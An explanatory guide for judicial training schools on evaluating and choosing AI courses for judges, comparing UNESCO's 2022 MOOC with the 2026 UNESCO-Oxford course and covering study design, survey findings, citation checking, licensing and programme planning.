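A judicial school could run a fairly modest study to find out whether the course works, but it would first need a testable aim. UNESCO's *MOOC on Artificial Intelligence the Rule of Law* (2022) refers to engaging judicial operators in a "global and timely discussion", which is hard to measure. The Council of Europe, whose commission on the efficiency of justice has written a model technology curriculum for judges, wants judges to be able to assess both the potential and the risks of AI in judicial processes. A school can test whether judges are able to do this.

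The school would recruit judges and prosecutors and randomly assign half of them to take the course now and the other half to wait until the study was over. Everyone would answer questions about the same short case files before the course, just after it and six months later. In one file, a vendor might offer a risk-scoring tool and quote only its overall accuracy. In another, a clerk might approve nearly every suggestion a sorting program makes. A third could involve police use of facial recognition.

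At least one file should describe a sound tool with sensible safeguards. Otherwise a judge could score well by objecting to everything, and the school might mistake general suspicion of AI for good judgment. The questions should stay within what the course covers, so a case about who pays for a driverless car accident would be unfair. Two people who don't know which judges took the course would mark the answers against criteria the school had set in advance.

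The comparison group is essential because people improve when they see the same cases again, and because they learn about AI from the news and from colleagues. Take some made-up scores out of 100:

| | Before | Just after | Six months later |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Course group | 50 | 65 | 60 |
| Comparison group | 50 | 57 | 57 |
| Difference | 0 | 8 | 3 |

Without the comparison group, the school would attribute a 15-point gain to the course. The real gain is 8 points, and only 3 of them last.

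The number of people needed depends on how small an effect the school wants to detect:

People per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (spread of scores ÷ smallest difference worth finding)²

The spread is the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. The two fixed numbers give the study an 80% chance of detecting the smallest difference if it is real, and a 5% chance of finding a difference if the course has no effect. With a spread of 15 points and a smallest difference of 5, the school needs 141 people per group. If three in ten miss the final test, it should start with about 202 per group, or just over 400 in all. That is about 7% of the people UNESCO has already reached. Adjusting for each person's first score would usually reduce the number needed.

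The school should include everyone it assigned to the course in its analysis, including those who dropped out, because the people who finish are likely to be the most motivated. Dropout would then shrink the measured effect. If only a fifth of the course group finished and the rest learned nothing, a gain of 8 points among those who finished would become 1.6 across the group, too small for this study to detect. To limit dropout, the school should give participants a working day to take the course.

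Case files test what judges can do when asked, so the school would also need to look at what they do in their work. At six months, it could ask both groups for examples of questions they had put to a vendor, an expert or their court's administrators about an AI tool. Where courts keep suitable logs, it could check whether the course group catches more of a tool's mistakes. Finding changes in the courts themselves would take a larger study that assigned whole courts to the training, since one trained judge among fifty is unlikely to change how the court buys software.

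## Choosing and using a course today

OpenAI released ChatGPT eight months after the 2022 course opened. Until then, judges had mostly encountered AI through systems that a court or police force had bought. Afterwards, any judge with a web browser could ask a chatbot to find a precedent or draft a ruling without telling anyone.

UNESCO surveyed judicial operators about AI from September to December 2023. More than 500 people in 96 countries answered, including judges, prosecutors, lawyers and court staff, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Guidelines for the use of AI Systems by Judiciary* (2024). Of those surveyed, 44% had used AI tools for work, but only 9% had guidelines or training from their organisations.

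Juan David Gutiérrez, who helped design and run the survey, gave more detail when UNESCO presented the results in May 2024. According to Digital Watch's transcript, 71% of those who had used the tools were on free versions, 12% paid for their own subscription and 16% had access through their organisation. A court that checks only the software it has bought would miss most of what its judges use. People used chatbots mainly to search for legislation, case law and legal doctrine, but also to summarise documents, improve the grammar or tone of a text, and write emails.

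The sample averages about five people per country, which is too few to describe any one country. People who already used chatbots may also have been more willing to answer. The 44% seems to combine occasional and daily users, and the figures on access may include people who used chatbots only outside work. The survey is now three years old, but the United Nations Development Programme still relied on it in June 2026 when it warned of a training gap in Asia and the Pacific (UNDP, 2026). The share of judges who use AI is probably much higher today.

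The 9% figure is also easy to misread because sources describe it differently. UNESCO (2024) described it as the share of judicial operators who had received training or guidelines. *Future-Proofing the Legal Profession*, from the European criminal justice project FAIR-PReSONS, describes it more narrowly as the share whose organisations had provided training or guidelines. Under the narrower wording, a judge who took UNESCO's 2022 course on her own initiative could truthfully answer that her court had provided neither.

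### What judges now need to learn

The most obvious gap in the 2022 syllabus is how to check chatbot-written text. Chatbots can invent cases that look real, and lawyers have cited them in court. Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals* (2025) reports that false AI-generated arguments in the UK High Court led to delays, extra costs and fines.

To check a citation, a judge or clerk should look the case up in a legal database rather than ask the chatbot whether it exists. They should confirm that the court, date and parties match, read the cited passage to see whether it supports the point, and check that no later ruling or statute has superseded the case.

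Checking a sample of a chatbot's citations isn't enough. If, hypothetically, 98% of them are correct and errors are independent, the chance that a draft with 20 citations contains at least one wrong one is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

Omissions are harder to catch, because a summary can be accurate in every sentence and still leave out the argument that should have decided the case. The judge will notice only if she goes back to the file. Spain's judicial council issued an instruction on AI in 2026. Montalbán Losada, Piñeiro Vilas and Serrano (2026), in *Boletín Inteligencia Artificial*, discuss the risk that judges there gradually hand over their judgment without noticing. Piñeiro Vilas argues that judicial independence should include "cognitive independence", a judge's real ability to form her own view. As a simple precaution, a judge can write down a provisional view before she reads the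 machine's draft.

Judges also need to know what they may type into a chatbot, because someone who pastes a sealed file into a free account has given it to an outside company. Judges need to deal with fake evidence too. UNDP's *Strengthening Judicial Capacity on the Ethical and Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a judges' workshop in Bangkok where the researcher Jon Truby warned that courts would increasingly have to verify recordings, financial statements and health records that they used to assume were genuine.

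### The 2026 course

UNESCO made its second course on AI with the University of Oxford's Faculty of Law, Blavatnik School of Government and Saïd Business School. The academic directors are Ignacio Cofone, a professor of law and regulation of AI, and Philippa Webb, a professor of public international law. The course is free, with funding from UNESCO and support from the European Union. It has six self-paced modules and requires no technical background.

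The newer course is closer to a judge's daily work than the 2022 course. According to the Oxford Faculty of Law, learners work through scenarios on AI-generated evidence, generative drafting tools and risk assessment systems, and consider how fair trial principles apply to each. They practise deciding which safeguards to ask for before relying on a tool, and distinguishing tools that assist a decision from those that replace the person making it. They also study the right to a reasoned decision, which matters when a judge has adopted a text she could not have explained herself. Other topics include access to justice and the effect of AI on women and marginalised groups (Pingen, 2026, *Course on AI, Justice, and the Rule of Law*).

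The course comes with an AI and Rule of Law Checklist for examining AI systems and their outputs, including outputs that a party offers as evidence. A checklist helps judges remember what to ask, but they still have to recognise a bad answer. UNESCO (2026) called the Checklist "pioneering" but did not list its questions in the launch statement, so a school should read the Checklist before planning lessons around it.

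Sources disagree about the course's length. UNESCO's launch statement gave about 12 guided hours, while the Oxford Faculty of Law gives about 18. Optional reading doesn't explain the difference, because UNESCO listed it separately from the 12 hours and CCJ Academy lists it separately from the 18. The course doesn't seem to have changed length at the launch either, since Pingen gave 18 hours in an article dated 1 April and CCJ Academy gave the same figure once the course was open. Eighteen hours, or three per module, is the better figure to plan with, because more sources support it and a school can handle spare time more easily than a shortage.

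The course opened in English only, with French and Spanish versions due in June 2026. It is unclear whether either has appeared, so a school that needs one can check the enrolment page first. Cherwell's *Oxford and UNESCO launch a free global course on AI* (2026), a student newspaper report, mentions talks about further languages. UNESCO and Oxford also run a course for judges on freedom of expression. It is available in seven languages, according to the Oxford Faculty of Law's *UNESCO-Oxford Multilingual Massive Open Online Course (MOOC) on Freedom of Expression* (2026), so a UNESCO-Oxford course in Arabic or Chinese is probably that one.

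Exeter College (2026), where Webb is a fellow, reported that the course was available to up to 100,000 judges and judicial professionals in 100 countries. That maximum is about 17 times the number UNESCO said it had reached with the 2022 course. None of the course's announcements gives actual enrolment. Turkey's Council of Higher Education, YÖK (2026), said that supreme courts, judicial academies and law faculties could all take part. Announcements like this may bring in whole institutions.

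### How the two courses compare

| | 2022 course | 2026 course |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 4.5 to 6 hours on atingi | about 18 hours (12 in UNESCO's launch statement) |
| Languages | Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish | English; French and Spanish due in June 2026 |
| Main content | AI in courts and investigations, online courts, bias, human rights, governance | AI-generated evidence, drafting tools, risk assessment, fair trial, bias, women's rights |
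| Exercises | short quizzes | scenarios, reflective exercises, the Checklist |
| Certificate | one for each module on atingi, after a final quiz | University of Oxford digital certificate of completion |
| Licence | CC BY-SA 3.0 IGO on atingi | no open licence announced |
| Availability | self-paced on atingi | self-paced, open since 27 April 2026 |

The 2026 course is the better choice for an individual judge who reads English and has the time. It covers the tools she is most likely to encounter and gives her a chance to practise. It should also stay current longer, since Cherwell reports that Oxford holds the master files and can update the content.

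The 2022 course suits people who have one day to spare. For a court with 100 judges, the 2026 course would take 1,800 hours of judges' time in total, or about 240 working days, while the 2022 course would take at most 600 hours, or about 80 days. A court that can't release judges for more than two days each may do better with the 2022 course and a practical session of its own.

The older course's other advantage is its range of languages. Even if the French and Spanish versions of the 2026 course are now open, only the 2022 course covers Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese and Russian. The seven languages are those of the original course on the National Judicial College's site, but atingi describes its version in English, so a school should check that the lectures are still available in the language it wants.

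The licence matters most to schools. atingi publishes its version under CC BY-SA 3.0 IGO, a Creative Commons licence for material from intergovernmental organisations. A school may copy, cut, translate and rewrite the modules without asking permission, but it must credit the makers, indicate what it changed and avoid suggesting that UNESCO endorses the new version. If it distributes the result, it must use the same or a compatible licence.

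The duty to share alike covers adaptations but not separate material that a school teaches alongside them. If a school edits a lecture to include a local case, the new lecture falls under the licence, but a case file handed out with the unchanged lecture remains the school's own. Confidential material should therefore stay in a separate document. The school should also check for photographs or video clips that belong to someone else, since UNESCO can't license those.

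None of the announcements for the 2026 course offers similar rights. A school can send its judges to the course and discuss it afterwards, but it should get permission before copying or translating the videos.

### The Toolkit, the guidelines and workshops

A school that wants material it can edit, and that is newer than the 2022 lectures, can use UNESCO's *Global Toolkit*. Stankovich and colleagues wrote it for judicial training institutions and individual judges. The 212-page toolkit is available in English, French and Spanish, and a school can use its four modules for workshops, webinars or self-study. The Spanish edition, UNESCO's *Kit de herramientas global sobre IA y el Estado de derecho* (2023), has the same open licence as the atingi modules.

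The 2026 course draws on the Toolkit, so a school can use the Toolkit to teach some of the same material locally without copying Oxford's videos. This takes much more work than sending out a link to the course. A teacher would also have to add the court rules on generative AI that came after the Toolkit was published in 2023.

UNESCO's *Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals*, launched in December 2025, set out 15 principles and give recommendations for courts and individual judges. CADE's *UNESCO issues global guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in courts* explains that the recommendations cover everything from buying or designing a system to evaluating it in use, and that UNESCO meant them as a reference for national and local rules. Unlike the course, which trains judges, the guidelines can help a court write its own rules. For example, a court could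 forbid judges from entering confidential facts into a chatbot, and training could show them why.

They can also lead to binding rules. Paraguay's Supreme Court has adopted a policy on AI with UNESCO's help, according to Digital Watch's *Paraguay introduces AI rules for courts with UNESCO support*. European schools have a second text, the *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025), which the CEPEJ, the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice, adopted in the same week as UNESCO's launch.

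In a workshop, judges can argue with each other and with a trainer, which they can't do with a recorded lecture. In 2025, UNESCO and UNDP ran a three-day workshop in Bangkok for 27 judges from 13 Asia-Pacific countries, with support from the Thailand Institute of Justice. One of the experts, Peerapat Chokesuwattanaskul, asked why people should call a pattern biased if it reflects reality, and answered that even accurate correlations can reinforce structural discrimination. Judges are likely to disagree about that, and they learn more from defending a position than from picking an answer in a quiz.

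The drawback is that a workshop reaches few people. UNESCO would need about 219 workshops of this size to reach as many people as it counted for the 2022 course. It makes more sense to invite people who will train others. If each of the 27 judges taught 30 colleagues, the workshop would reach another 810 people. UNDP's account doesn't mention such a plan, or any test of what the judges learned.

### Building a programme

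A school should start by finding out what its judges and court staff already do with AI. UNESCO's guidelines recommend that courts review this regularly, according to *UNESCO Sets Guidelines for AI Use in Courts*, a summary by the law firm Marval. The survey should be anonymous, since people won't readily admit to breaking a rule. It should ask about the past month, because "have you ever used AI" doesn't distinguish one experiment from daily use. It should also ask which tool people used, whose account it was, what they typed in and how they checked the result. The school should ask the court's technical staff about AI inside search, translation and transcription software too, as users may not know it is there.

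The answers should decide which material comes first:

| What the school finds | Where to start |
|---|---|
| Judges search or draft with free chatbots | 2026 scenario on drafting tools, plus local confidentiality rules |
| The court plans to buy a sorting or scoring tool | 2022 modules 2 and 4, plus the 2026 Checklist |
| Parties dispute whether recordings are genuine | 2026 scenario on AI-generated evidence |
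| Police rely on facial recognition | 2022 module 5, plus local police law |
| The court plans to move cases online | 2022 module 3, with its two case studies updated |

The school then has to replace outdated examples. UNDP offers several recent ones from Asia. In a pilot in the Philippines, AI cut transcription time by half on average, and accuracy rose from 70% to as much as 95%. A teacher can use this example to discuss what people still have to correct. If accuracy is measured by word, a 10,000-word hearing transcribed at 95% accuracy still has about 500 errors, and one missing "not" could reverse the meaning of a sentence.

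Large claims also make good exercises. Digital Watch reports that AI-assisted tools in Argentina increased case processing by nearly 300%, which would mean almost four times as many cases. Judges could list what they would need to know before believing this, such as whether the figure covers whole cases or only routine documents, what the court compared it with, and whether the number of successful appeals changed. Fortune (2024) describes a smaller use in Argentina, where judges have a language model summarise their decisions in plain language. Learners can compare such a summary with the ruling and check for missing conditions or exceptions.

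The school has to teach local law, because neither course can cover every country's. The rules vary even on a simple question like disclosure. New Zealand's courts don't require lawyers to disclose that they used generative AI unless the court asks, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix C*. Paraguay's policy requires disclosure when AI tools influence judicial processes. A judge couldn't work out either rule from the general principle of transparency alone. Where a country has no rules yet, the school can teach UNESCO's guidelines, as long as it makes clear that they aren't law.

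For the practical session, the FAIR-PReSONS article recommends starting from actual harms instead of general principles. Learners identify who an AI system could hurt and how, measure the risk, and deal with it before the court introduces the system. This suits judges, who are used to reasoning from facts.

A school could use a made-up case in which a clerk has drafted a bail ruling with a free chatbot. The draft cites one sound precedent, one that doesn't exist, and one that a higher court has since overruled. Its summary of the facts leaves out a medical report. Small groups get 40 minutes, the full file and access to a legal database. They have to correct the draft, decide whether the clerk broke confidentiality rules, and say what, if anything, the court should tell the parties. Another group gets a draft with no errors, so the school can see whether people find faults that aren't there.

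The last step is to test what learners can do with cases they haven't seen. A small school may not be able to run a randomised study, but it can give learners a few short cases before the training and different cases of similar difficulty some months later. Giving half the learners the two sets in the opposite order allows for one set being easier.

### Likely failures

The certificate carries Oxford's name, but it certifies completion and is not proof of competence. None of the course's announcements describes an exam, so a court that lets certified judges approve AI tools on their own would be relying on a skill that nobody has tested. It would be safer to ask a candidate to review a real vendor proposal and explain what is missing.

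It is a mistake to train judges but not the clerks and assistants who prepare their drafts. If a clerk uses a chatbot without saying so, even a well-trained judge may not know to check the draft for AI errors. Judges and clerks should at least attend the practical session together and agree on how clerks will mark AI-assisted text.

Training also can't make up for the lack of a suitable tool. Judges with heavy caseloads use free chatbots because they save time, and a lesson on confidentiality doesn't reduce the caseload. If the court wants them to stop pasting files into public chatbots, it needs to offer an approved alternative or say plainly which tasks they must do without AI.

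An adapted course goes out of date unless someone is responsible for updating it. When a school translates or rewrites a module, later corrections to the original won't appear in the school's copy. The school should put a review date on every lesson and name the person who will check the cases, local rules and links.
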